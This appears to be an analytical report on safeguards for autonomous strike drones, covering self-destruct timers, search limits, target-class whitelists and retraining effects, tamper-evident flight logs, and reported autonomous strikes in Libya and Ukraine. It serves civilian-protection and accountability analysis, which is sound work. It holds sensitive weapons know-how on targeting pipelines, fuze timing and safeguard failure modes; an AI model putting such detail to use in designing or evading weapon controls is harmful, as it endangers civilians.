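A drone's warhead can stay live after the drone has landed. Flying takes hundreds of watts, but a simple trigger circuit can run on a hundredth of a watt. If a drone lands with 10 watt-hours left in its battery, it could power such a circuit for 1,000 hours, or nearly 42 days. That is longer than the 30-day self-destruction limit for scattered anti-personnel mines.

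Whether the mine rules cover a drone on the ground depends on its purpose. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for someone to approach arguably fits. The 10 percent and one-in-a-thousand limits would apply if it waits for people, but only the "feasible" clause would apply if it waits for trucks. A strike drone that has crashed without exploding is not a mine, because it wasn't designed to explode when someone approaches or touches it, so no treaty sets a numerical limit on how long it may stay dangerous. Draft rules under discussion in Geneva mention self-destruction for autonomous weapons, but by September 2026 American and Russian opposition had put their adoption in doubt, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous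 weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

### What a search limit buys

A drone that searches for ten minutes at 30 m/s covers 18 km. If its sensor sees a strip 200 m wide and it never crosses its own path, it sweeps

$$A = w\,v\,T = 0.2 \times 0.03 \times 600 = 3.6 \text{ km}^2.$$

That is nearly all of the 2 km square from the geofence examples. But those 3.6 km² could lie anywhere within 18 km of the starting point, an area of about 1,000 km². A timer limits only how much ground the drone searches, so a geofence is still needed to limit where it searches.

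The benefit to civilians is harder to see. Suppose each square kilometre holds 0.3 enemy vehicles, of which the software recognises 90 percent, and five civilian vehicles, of which it mistakes 1 percent for military ones. The drone attacks the first object it accepts. If the vehicles are scattered at random, it will accept 0.27 real targets and 0.05 wrong ones per square kilometre, and the chance of a wrong attack is

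$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0.05}{0.32}\left(1 - e^{-0.32A}\right).$$

| Search limit | Area swept | Hits a real target | Hits a wrong object | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.8 km² | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 3.6 km² | 58% | 11% | 32% |
| 20 minutes | 7.2 km² | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| 40 minutes | 14.4 km² | 84% | 15% | 1% |

Cutting the search from 20 minutes to five halves the number of both wrong and right attacks. In every row, about 16 percent of attacks hit something they should not. A commander who launches twice as many drones to make up for the shorter search will end up with as many wrong strikes as before.

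A timer does even less against a badly broken recognition model, so on a single-use drone it mainly protects against rare mistakes. If an update made the software accept half of all civilian vehicles, the drone would attack something after about one minute on average, long before a ten-minute limit. Scharre's comparison of the Harpy with the faster HARM missile still holds, because in that case the defect matters only when a rare object comes into view.

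A time limit on searching helps more than the table suggests when information goes stale. Suppose a reconnaissance crew sees three armoured vehicles leave a wood at 10 m/s. After ten minutes they could be anywhere within 6 km, an area of 113 km². A drone still searching near the wood has little chance of finding them, but it is as likely as before to come across a farmer's truck. A sensible search limit therefore depends on the age of the sighting and how fast the target can move, and battery endurance is a poor substitute. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 also limits an engagement to a timeframe and an area.

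Existing loitering munitions vary widely in how long they can fly. IDGA, a defence trade site, gives the American Switchblade 300 an endurance of 20 minutes and the larger 600 model 40 minutes. The British Fire Shadow could fly for six hours, according to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*. People choose the targets for these weapons, but an autonomous version could search for just as long if only its endurance limited it.

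### When the search runs out

Loitering munitions, which circle while they look for a target, differ in what they do if they find none. Those that Israeli and American firms developed in the 1990s self-destructed, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2017). The later Israeli SkyStriker can return and land with a parachute and an airbag, which saves an expensive weapon and leaves no warhead in a field.

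Cheap drones can seldom spare the endurance for a return flight. Suppose a drone has 20 minutes of endurance and the search area is 15 km away. At 30 m/s each leg takes 8.3 minutes, so the drone can search for 11.7 minutes on a one-way mission but only 3.3 minutes if it has to return. Most armies would choose the longer search, and would then have to decide where the warhead should go if the drone finds no target.

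Many loitering munitions also let the operator call off an attack, which is known as a wave-off. SkyStriker's operator can do this until two seconds before impact, when the weapon, at its top speed of 185 km/h, is about 100 m from the target. The Switchblade can break off an attack and start another. Unlike a timer, a wave-off can stop a particular wrong strike. But it needs a working radio link and a person who is watching, and an autonomous weapon under jamming may have neither, so a wave-off cannot count as a hard limit. If the link fails, the timer is the only one of the two safeguards that still works.

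### Which timers survive an update

Like a geofence, a search limit reliably stays in force after updates only if it runs on hardware that the updates do not change, such as the safety board of the three-board drone, which has its own clock.

The limit also depends on the clock starting on time and not being reset by mistake. If the mission software signals when the search begins, a faulty version might never send the signal, or might send it every nine minutes and keep restarting a ten-minute count. The safety kernel should start the count itself, either when it detects the acceleration of launch or when its own position estimate enters the attack area. Starting at launch is more robust because it needs no position estimate, but the limit must then include the flight out. If the board restarts after nine minutes and counts again from zero, a ten-minute limit becomes nineteen minutes. The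 board can avoid this by saving the elapsed time every few seconds, or by staying unarmed after any reset in flight.

A live limit can work without software. If the fuze has its own one-watt-hour battery, with a resistor across it that draws 20 milliwatts, the battery will be flat in about 50 hours, whatever code is running elsewhere. Cold weather and manufacturing differences will shift that time, so the maker has to measure it. A larger battery will lengthen it without any change to the code. The explosive is still there when the battery dies, so a clearance team has to treat the wreck as dangerous, as it would an M85.

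### A mine waits, a drone chooses

The mine rules are a precedent for the live limit. States wrote numerical limits into a treaty and built mechanisms to meet them, and the same two-stage design, a self-destruct with an independent back-up, would suit a landed drone. If 200,000 drones a year ended their search without a target, a self-destruct that failed 10 percent of the time would leave 20,000 live warheads, and a back-up that failed 1 percent of the time would cut that to 200. With no back-up and a self-destruct like the M85's, which failed in 9 of 35 cases in the Norwegian trial, about 51,000 warheads would remain live.

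The precedent is much weaker for the search limit. A mine stays where it fell, and the protocol requires its user to record that area and warn civilians where circumstances allow. Its trigger does not change after it leaves the factory. It harms people who walk or drive up to it, so shortening its active life by a day gives them one less day of danger. A searching drone flies to people over unmarked ground and selects which of them to attack using a recognition model that may be only three weeks old. It can attack the wrong person in the first minute, before the time limit has any effect.

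Sensor-fuzed submunitions are more similar to searching drones because they also select their own targets. For these, the cluster munitions convention requires more than a timer. It also sets a maximum number and a minimum weight, and requires each submunition to detect a single target. Most small drones would fail at least one of those conditions if they were submunitions. A carrier aircraft that released a dozen 3 kg attack drones would fail on both number and weight, though lawyers could argue over whether a reusable carrier is a "munition". The convention does not specify how often a submunition must identify its target correctly.

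## Restricting autonomous attack to listed classes of target

Unlike a fence or a timer, a target-class whitelist directly addresses the worst mistake, hitting the wrong thing. The list names classes such as "tank" or "air-defence radar", but the weapon's sensors detect only radio pulses or patterns of light, so the weapon needs a way to match those signals to the listed classes. How it does this determines whether the list still permits the same targets after an update.

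### Recognising a radar by its signal

An anti-radar weapon of the Harpy's kind measures the pulses that reach its antenna: their frequency, their length and the interval between them. Its software groups the pulses that seem to come from one transmitter and compares the group with a stored library. An invented entry might read:

- frequency from 2.9 to 3.1 GHz
- pulse length from 5 to 7 microseconds
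- interval between pulses from 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds

If the signal falls within all three ranges, the weapon gives it the entry's name, checks that the name is on the list for this mission, and attacks.

An engineer can read such an entry and work out what would set the weapon off. Suppose the enemy retunes a radar and an update widens the first range to 2.7–3.1 GHz. A reviewer can look up what else transmits there, find that many airport radars use 2.7 to 2.9 GHz, and reject the update before anyone flies with it. Freezing the library therefore comes close to freezing the weapon's behaviour, as long as the receiver's measuring software stays the same. But a weapon with a frozen library ignores any radar whose signal has moved outside the stored ranges.

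### Recognising a vehicle by its image

A camera-guided weapon relies on a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures. A typical sequence has six steps:

1. The software shrinks the camera image to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels.
2. The network draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score $z_i$ for every class it knows.
3. The software converts the scores into confidence values between 0 and 1. A common formula is $c_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Scores of 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor" give "tank" a confidence of 0.84.
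4. It drops every box whose best confidence is below a threshold, say 0.8.
5. It checks whether the winning label is on the list.
6. If so, and if the limits on position and time also hold, the safety kernel lets the fuze arm.

The weapon checks the list only at step 5, and the check uses only the network's label. If the network labels a tractor "tank" with a confidence of 0.84, the check works as designed and the weapon attacks the tractor. The confidence value offers limited protection because this formula only compares the known classes with one another. The values always add up to 1, so even an object unlike anything in the training pictures gets a label.

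### The name and the trigger

In a 2019 discussion paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, used the term "target profile" for the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. The profile never perfectly matches the set of things that the designer wanted to hit.

Landmines are the simplest case. The legal definition of an anti-personnel mine refers to a person, but a common target profile is "anything that presses down with more than 10 kg", which includes children, sheep and cars. For an anti-vehicle mine, the threshold might be 150 kg. Article 36 also describes a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. If engineers test it only on armoured vehicles, they might tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, although it would also attack a bus.

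Nobody can write down a trained network's target profile the way they can easily write down a mine's. Article 36 warns that the objects the network wrongly accepts may not look like the target to a person.

### What retraining does to a fixed list

Let $f_k(x)$ be the label that version $k$ of the network gives to an image $x$, and $c_k(x)$ its confidence. Let $L$ be the list and $\tau$ the threshold. The weapon may attack whatever produces an image in the set

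$$P_k = \{\,x : f_k(x) \in L \ \text{ and } \ c_k(x) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

$P_k$ is the target profile. A hard limit can fix the list $L$ and $\tau$, but each update replaces $f_k$ and $c_k$. This changes the profile even though the list stays the same, because the retrained network determines which objects receive the names on the list.

In research on ordinary image recognition, a negative flip occurs when a new model gets wrong an image that the old model got right. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a network on some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then trained a replacement on those classes plus new ones. On the old classes, the error rate rose only from 25.55 to 28.40 percent, but 9.15 percent of the images went from right to wrong and about 6.3 percent went from wrong to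 right.

An update that lowers the average error rate can also introduce new errors. In a second set of runs, the replacement had a lower error rate on the old classes, 22.32 percent, but still got 6.14 percent of the images newly wrong. Ricci and colleagues explain that each added class narrows the margins between the existing ones, so images near a border end up on the other side. An army adds a class in this way when it trains its software to recognize a new enemy vehicle. Their training method cut the 9.15 percent to about 6. A military network with a dozen classes may well make these new errors less often than one trained on ImageNet, but no public figure exists for a military network.

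Retraining may also move closer to the front. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Mushtra-E, a Russian product that automates the full cycle of collecting images, retraining a network and loading it back onto drones. One version, for tactical units in the field, accepts only images from the user's own aircraft. Two units with the same drone and the same list of permitted targets could then have different target profiles within weeks. CSIS found no public confirmation that AI software from Mushtra-E's maker runs on drones in service.

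Article 36 does not object to changing a profile between uses, as long as someone has approved the new one and the commander understands it. An update every three weeks would require about 17 approvals a year.

### One tank among fifty civilian vehicles

Even a good network can be wrong about half of what it flags. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and that the search area holds one tank for every 50 civilian vehicles. For each tank, it flags 0.95 real tanks on average and $50 \times 0.02 = 1$ civilian vehicle. The share of flagged vehicles that are tanks is

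$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 1.00} = 49\%.$$

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Share of flagged vehicles that are tanks |
|---|---|
| As above | 49% |
| Network recognises every tank | 50% |
| False alarms fall from 2% to 0.2% | 90% |
| One tank per 5 civilian vehicles | 90% |
| One tank per 500 civilian vehicles | 9% |

Reducing false alarms makes the weapon much safer, while improving detection hardly helps. A commander can also make it much safer by using the geofence to limit the search to areas with few civilian vehicles. The same software and target list can therefore be reasonably safe along a trench line but very dangerous on a main road.

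A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms. If it lowered detection to 70 percent and false alarms to 0.3 percent, the share of real tanks would rise to 82 percent. But the threshold has the same weakness as the list. If the next version assigns higher confidence scores to everything, a fixed threshold of 0.9 will let through objects that it used to stop.

It also matters whether the 2 percent error rate is per frame or per vehicle. A drone sees a vehicle in many frames, and if one frame above the threshold is enough, each frame is another chance for a mistake. With 25 independent frames, a 2 percent error rate per frame becomes about 40 percent per vehicle. Real frames of the same tractor in the same light are far from independent, so the true figure would lie between 2 and 40 percent. Testers need to measure the error rate per vehicle, over the drone's whole approach.

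### Camouflage, distance, weather and new vehicles

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, gives the clearest recent measurement of how camouflage affects object detection. The researchers trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle and scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how accurately it finds, labels and outlines objects. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

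They then used an image generator to paint artificial camouflage onto the training pictures, which brought the score back to 69.9. An army could do this within days of meeting new camouflage, without waiting for real photographs. But an update that fixes one weakness can create another. When they fine-tuned the generator on a small set of real camouflage photographs and used a larger share of its pictures in training, the score on multi-spectral camouflage, a special covering that general image generators reproduce poorly, rose from 70.9 to 79.8, but the score on foliage fell from 74.2 to 62.9.

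These pictures were taken close up from the ground, and people could usually see the vehicle well. Most of the difficulty was in telling military vehicles apart, but confusing two that are both on the list does not change whether the weapon may attack. The test did not include civilian vehicles, so it did not measure how often the detector would mistake one for a tank.

Drones usually see their targets from further away. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors, none of them trained on military images, on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The best detector scored just under 30 out of 100 on a lenient measure. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 on a stricter measure.

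"Small" in that study means less than 32 by 32 pixels. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a tank 7 m long spans 32 pixels at about 120 m, a distance that a drone flying at 25 m/s covers in about five seconds. A drone that picks its target from farther away therefore has to detect it at the size where detectors perform worst, unless it has a zoom lens or a higher-resolution camera.

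Armies that train detectors on their own battlefield footage should do considerably better, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Their test was also easier than a weapon's task in one respect, because it merged tanks, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", so a detector could score perfectly without distinguishing a tank from a van.

Good figures for weather are harder to find. The Norwegian footage includes snow and the French footage some rain, but the study has no separate scores for either. Infrared cameras work at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes how their images change with weather, time of day, altitude and the sensor. Neither the Dutch test nor the European one included decoys, which an enemy builds to match the target profile.

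New vehicle types cause a different problem. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that classifiers often accept an unknown object with high confidence if it resembles a class they know, and that a more powerful network can make this worse. They tested classifiers on images of birds and aircraft types, and on general photographs. If the finding carries over to weapons, a harvester the network has never seen could pass as an armoured vehicle, and raising the confidence threshold would not stop it, because the confidence is already high. Their remedy checks whether there is enough evidence for the class the network has chosen, and it substantially reduced such errors.

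### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U is the best documented of the camera-guided drones that may choose their own targets. Ukrainian specialists have taken captured ones apart and found a good camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer able to run a recognition network. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) also reports a 128-gigabyte drive of stored images, which the drone can compare with the ground below to find its way. According to CSIS, drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. A drone without a link cannot receive an operator's approval during flight, but it could still be flying to a place that somebody chose before launch.

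Much less is certain about the software. CSIS reports that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an open detector from 2020, but also that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These statements are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally assigns a class to every object it detects. Nobody has published the V2U's target classes, threshold or error rate, or established whether it has a list of classes at all. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* sensibly notes that recognition depends on how well the drone's makers trained the models, and describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable.

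CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection. That may be right, but the drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. If none was, the software may have had no list that excluded civilian vehicles, or it may have had one and mislabeled those vehicles, and an observer on the ground could not tell which.

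Most other drones in the war would need extra software to use a whitelist. According to CSIS, Russia's mass-produced Molniya follows a moving object that contrasts with its background once the operator has locked onto it, and does not distinguish between classes of target. CSIS notes elsewhere that target recognition is already routine on Ukrainian drones, but a person normally chooses the target.

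### Checks that stay put when the network changes

Requiring a frozen recognition model in the safety kernel to agree with the updated model gives up much of an update's benefit against new camouflage, but it also limits false alarms. If the frozen model wrongly accepts 2 percent of civilian vehicles, the combined rate can't exceed 2 percent even if an update accepts all of them, as long as the traffic resembles the traffic in the tests.

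In normal use, the benefit depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and together they still recognise 90 percent of tanks. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.04 percent of civilian vehicles, and in the one-in-50 example 98 percent of flagged vehicles would be tanks. If the frozen model also accepts half of the civilian vehicles that the new model wrongly accepts, only 64 percent of flagged vehicles would be tanks. Two networks trained on similar pictures are probably closer to the second case.

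A cruder check may be more useful because it fails for different reasons. With a laser rangefinder, the kernel can calculate an object's size from its distance and the angle it spans. An object that spans 0.04 radians at 200 m is 8 m long. A rule that refuses anything under 5 m would exclude most cars, and repainting a vehicle would not change the result. The rule would still let through lorries, buses and harvesters, and the kernel would need its own simple way to outline the object.

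Requiring different sensors to agree extends the same idea. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines this approach at sea by testing whether a vessel moves like the class of boat it appears to be. On land, a thermal camera does little to distinguish military vehicles from tractors, which also have hot engines. Movement over time might separate a tank column from farm traffic, but a drone with a few minutes of battery rarely has time to watch.

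Fixed test sets work before the flight. The maker keeps a set of labelled images and runs every new version on it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) gives the standard measure, the negative flip rate over $N$ images:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and each $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's answer. For a weapon, a narrower count would be more useful: how many civilian objects did the old version refuse that the new one would attack? A tank that becomes a "howitzer" matters little, but an ambulance that becomes a "tank" should stop the update.

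A computer can run such a test on 3,000 images in minutes, whereas 3,000 trial flights would take months. If the old version accepted 60 of 3,000 civilian vehicles and the new one accepts 90, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the increase is almost four standard deviations. The images are the weak point, because they become outdated as the battlefield changes, and a maker who sees the same set every three weeks will end up tuning the network to pass it. A test authority could keep part of the set secret and regularly add new images, while retaining the old ones for comparison.

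Some proposals add a list of things never to attack, such as ambulances or anything bearing a red cross. Article 36 argues that such a list could leave civilians worse off, even though the list itself can only prevent strikes. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, while a never-attack list protects only what the software recognises, and many ambulances in a war are ordinary vans with muddy markings. Combatants might also misuse the emblems once they knew the weapon spared anything bearing them, and commanders might launch the weapon into places they would otherwise avoid. Article 36 suggests that operators should assess the danger to civilians as if the feature were absent. Used this way, a never-attack list seems worth having as a last chance to stop a mistake.

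### Military by nature

Some lists of target classes are much safer than others. The law of war allows attacks on objects that contribute to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, while a hotel full of soldiers qualifies by use, and only while the soldiers are there. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends a treaty rule that would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, warships and military radars.

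The ICRC gives two main reasons. First, the status of these objects is less likely to change between launch and strike, whereas a requisitioned van that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying vegetables by the afternoon. Second, they look less like civilian objects. A weapon that recognises a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one meant for the enemy's utility trucks may well hit the same model of truck carrying a fleeing family. The ICRC adds that most armies already use autonomous weapons in roughly this way.

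The rule would considerably limit an army in Ukraine, where both sides move many of their soldiers and supplies by pickup, van and motorcycle. It would also prohibit listing people as targets, as both the ICRC and Article 36 want.

Restricting attacks to listed classes of military object does not make every strike lawful, because lawfulness also depends on the object's condition, its surroundings and whose it is. A tank's crew may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a radar may stand beside a block of flats. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, though destroying it no longer brings any military advantage, and some Ukrainian towns display old Soviet tanks on plinths. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use T-72s, so listing "T-72" does not separate enemy tanks from friendly ones.

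A target list therefore also needs limits on where the weapon is used. In the ICRC's view, launching an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, even if troop carriers are the only listed target.

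## Recording software versions and sensor data so that a strike can be explained

A weapon can stay within all its limits and still destroy a farmer's van inside the permitted area. By the time anyone asks why, the drone has been destroyed and its maker may have replaced the software. A record of the flight cannot prevent such a strike, but it can help explain it.

### What investigators need

The sizes below are estimates for a 20-minute flight with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

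| Recorded item | Why investigators need it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the firmware, guidance code and recognition model | To identify the exact software | About 100 bytes |
| Settings and loaded limits | To see where, for how long and what the drone was allowed to attack | Tens of kilobytes |
| Position, its estimated error, and time | To reconstruct the path | 0.5 MB |
| Classifier outputs: every box, label and confidence value | To see what the software took each object for | 7 MB |
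| Monitor decisions | To see which commands the monitor passed or rejected, and why | 1 MB |
| Operator commands and the state of the radio link | To tell a person's choice from the software's | Under 0.1 MB |
| Camera pictures, as compressed video | To check the labels against the scene | 600 MB |

A cryptographic hash identifies the exact software file more reliably than a version name such as "4.2", because two different programs can have the same name, especially if units retrain their own models. The hash is a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 method, that a computer calculates from the whole file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The maker must also keep a copy of every version, because nobody can test a deleted file. At 50 MB per model and 17 updates a year, the archive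 would grow by 850 MB a year.

A cheap memory card can hold all of this, but a radio link may not be able to carry it. Without the video, the record is about 9 MB, which a 50 kilobit-per-second link would take 24 minutes to send, longer than the flight. The video would take almost 27 hours. *Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) therefore recommends an adjustable level of detail, so that logging does not fill the downlink or use too much power.

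### What flight logs already hold

Open-source flight stacks record much of the list. PX4's *ULog File Format* describes a log that opens with the software version, the type of board, an identifier for the individual vehicle and all its settings. Sensor readings, processor load and any changed settings follow. The log also marks gaps where the board could not keep up. If the file ends mid-message, the software that reads it discards that message and keeps the rest, which is useful after a crash. ArduPilot's logs also begin with the software version and board type, according to *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner*.

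These logs were meant for finding faults and are weaker as evidence. PX4's example of a version, "7f65e01", is a shortened identifier for the source code and does not prove what compiled program was on the board. Its seven characters allow only 268 million combinations, so a forger could probably produce altered source code with the same short identifier within minutes. PX4's standard fields have no entry for a recognition model, which normally runs on the companion computer, though a maker could add such an entry. The log format does not specify a signature, so anyone holding the memory card could edit the file.

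### Making changes detectable

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The safety kernel first hashes the versions, settings and limits together to get $h_0$. For each new log entry $m_i$, it then calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one piece of data follows the other. Each value depends on everything before it. If someone later changes entry 500, $h_{500}$ and every value after it will no longer match.

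But someone who holds the whole log can change entry 500 and recalculate the rest. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007), which applies such chains to the custody of evidence, warns that an attacker with a chain's first value could fake everything except the last. Someone else therefore has to hold a later value. If a ground station receives $h_{500}$ during the flight, nobody can alter the first 500 entries without detection. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes receipts of this kind, which let one device keep proof of another's log.

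Signatures show which device wrote a log entry, as long as the device's key stays secret. Someone who captures a drone may be able to extract its key. To protect earlier entries, the kernel can replace the key every second with a hash of that key and erase the old one. Earlier keys cannot be computed from the current one, so whoever extracts it cannot forge the entries signed before it.

None of this protects against an army that keeps the original keys and the only copy of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails of AI software agents, points out that trusting a log's operator fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, as the army that launched the weapon always is after a strike on civilians. A hash chain also protects data whether or not it is true, including a wrong position taken from spoofed satellite signals.

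### When the recorder explodes with the warhead

Data stored on a strike drone is harder to recover than data from an airliner's flight recorder, which usually survives a crash and reaches investigators. The drone's memory card sits next to an explosive, and anything that survives the strike lands on the enemy's side.

The simplest remedy is to register the software before launch. The crew's tablet collects the drone's serial number and the hashes of its software, settings and limits, and sends them to a register outside the unit. The safety board keeps the fuze unarmed unless the hashes still match at take-off, so a technician can't register one model and fly another. Jamming and the explosion can't affect this record, but it covers only the start of the flight.

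A short message sent before impact can add a record of how the flight ended. A hash of the configuration and the latest chain value take 32 bytes each. Position, time, target class and confidence fit in another 24 bytes, and a signature takes 64, which makes 152 bytes in total. Even a link of 1 kilobit per second can send that in 1.2 seconds. A link of 50 kilobits per second could send about 100 kB during a 16-second attack run, enough for five small pictures. However, the transmission may reveal the drone's position, and a jammer can block it.

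A drone with a working link can also stream its log to the ground station, which PX4 already supports. The ground station then has a copy up to the moment the link fails, which on many flights is during the final approach, just as the software takes over from the pilot.

A hardened recorder is the least suitable option. The type used in airliners can survive a 1,100°C fire for an hour but weighs 4 or 5 kg, more than many small strike drones. A memory chip in a steel capsule would be lighter and might survive some explosions, but the enemy would usually find it first.

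Registration is cheap enough for every drone and should be the minimum. The short message is worth adding on drones with a transmitter, because without it investigators know which software the drone was running but not what that software did.

### Three versions in six weeks

A hypothetical unit with 12 drones receives version A of their recognition model in week 1, B in week 3 and C in week 5. Two days after C arrives, technicians have installed it on three of the drones, and the other nine still run B. That afternoon, one of the 12 drones destroys a van and kills the driver.

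Suppose nobody registered the versions. Investigators photograph a similar van from the air and run both models on 100 pictures. B labels the van an armoured carrier in 30 of them and C in two. If each drone was equally likely to have flown the mission, and the cause was a wrong label, the chance that the drone was running B is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.30}{9 \times 0.30 + 3 \times 0.02} = 98\%.$$

If C had made the mistake in 20 pictures, the figure would fall to 82 percent. Both figures also depend on how closely the test pictures resemble what the drone saw.

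With a register, the investigators can look up the drone and see that it ran B. If its last message included a picture, engineers can run all three versions on that picture. Suppose A and C classify the van as a lorry, and B classifies it as an armoured carrier with a confidence of 0.86. Then B introduced the fault and C removed it, perhaps by accident. The unit should ground its eight remaining B drones until it has updated them, and the investigators should re-examine other strikes by drones running B.

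The wrong label is only one possible cause, and each of the others would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| The model mislabelled the van | A listed class on the van's box in the last pictures |
| An operator chose the van | A target command shortly before the attack |
| The crew loaded the wrong area | Boundary data that differ from the commander's order |
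| The drone aimed at something else and missed | An aim point away from the van |
| The monitor failed | A command outside the limits that the monitor passed |

Even a complete record would not settle who was responsible. The maker trained B, a test office may have approved it without trying it on vans, and the commander launched it where vans were driving. Investigators could use the record to establish what happened and when, but they would also need test reports, orders and interviews to establish what each party knew or should have checked. This is true whether they act under existing law or under the duties to investigate in the draft Geneva text.

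### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack shows what happens without such a record. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that forces of the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020, and that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, hunted the troops down. It said the autonomous weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

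The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked, and a drone that does not require a link may still have one. The passage gives no date, place or casualty count for any Kargu-2 attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

The source of the claim is unclear. Trimble reported in *UN*, an Aviation Week article, that a footnote attributed it to a single confidential source. The footnote reads "Confidential source", but it follows a later sentence about jamming and may refer only to that sentence.

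Experts read the passage differently. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the ICRC, reprints parts of a 2021 article from The Verge in which the researcher Zachary Kallenborn says the Panel's wording "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the Kargu-2 can be used that way but doubts that anyone knows whether it was. McDonald also notes that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

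STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkey could field an autonomous strike capability but that a person always gives the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But Demir was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedures, and the Panel had written about Turkish-backed Libyan forces.

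*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that witnesses on the ground could not have determined whether the drone acted autonomously, because an autonomous drone looks like any other. It adds that even taking the weapon apart may not reveal what it can do. A flight record could have shown what it did in this strike. Investigators would have needed only the state of the link, any operator commands and the time at which the drone chose its target. Without that data, the Panel's suggestion is plausible but unproven.

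### What investigators have recovered in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have had much more evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it towards the station, and Ukrainian officials believe its software then chose the final target, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a CSIS analyst called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing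 civilians.

Several findings suggest that the drone was autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. Because the Russians had not encrypted the computer, Ukrainian specialists could view its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the types of object it would attack.

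These findings differ in strength. As DroneXL notes, a drone without an antenna may be flying to fixed coordinates, and a chip shows only that the hardware was there. Readable target code is much better evidence, but it shows what a drone could attack, not what it chose on a particular flight, so DroneXL goes too far in treating it as proof of what the computer was doing. None of the three accounts mentions a camera picture, confidence value or logged decision from the fatal flight, so the claim about the propane tanks is an inference, though a reasonable one.

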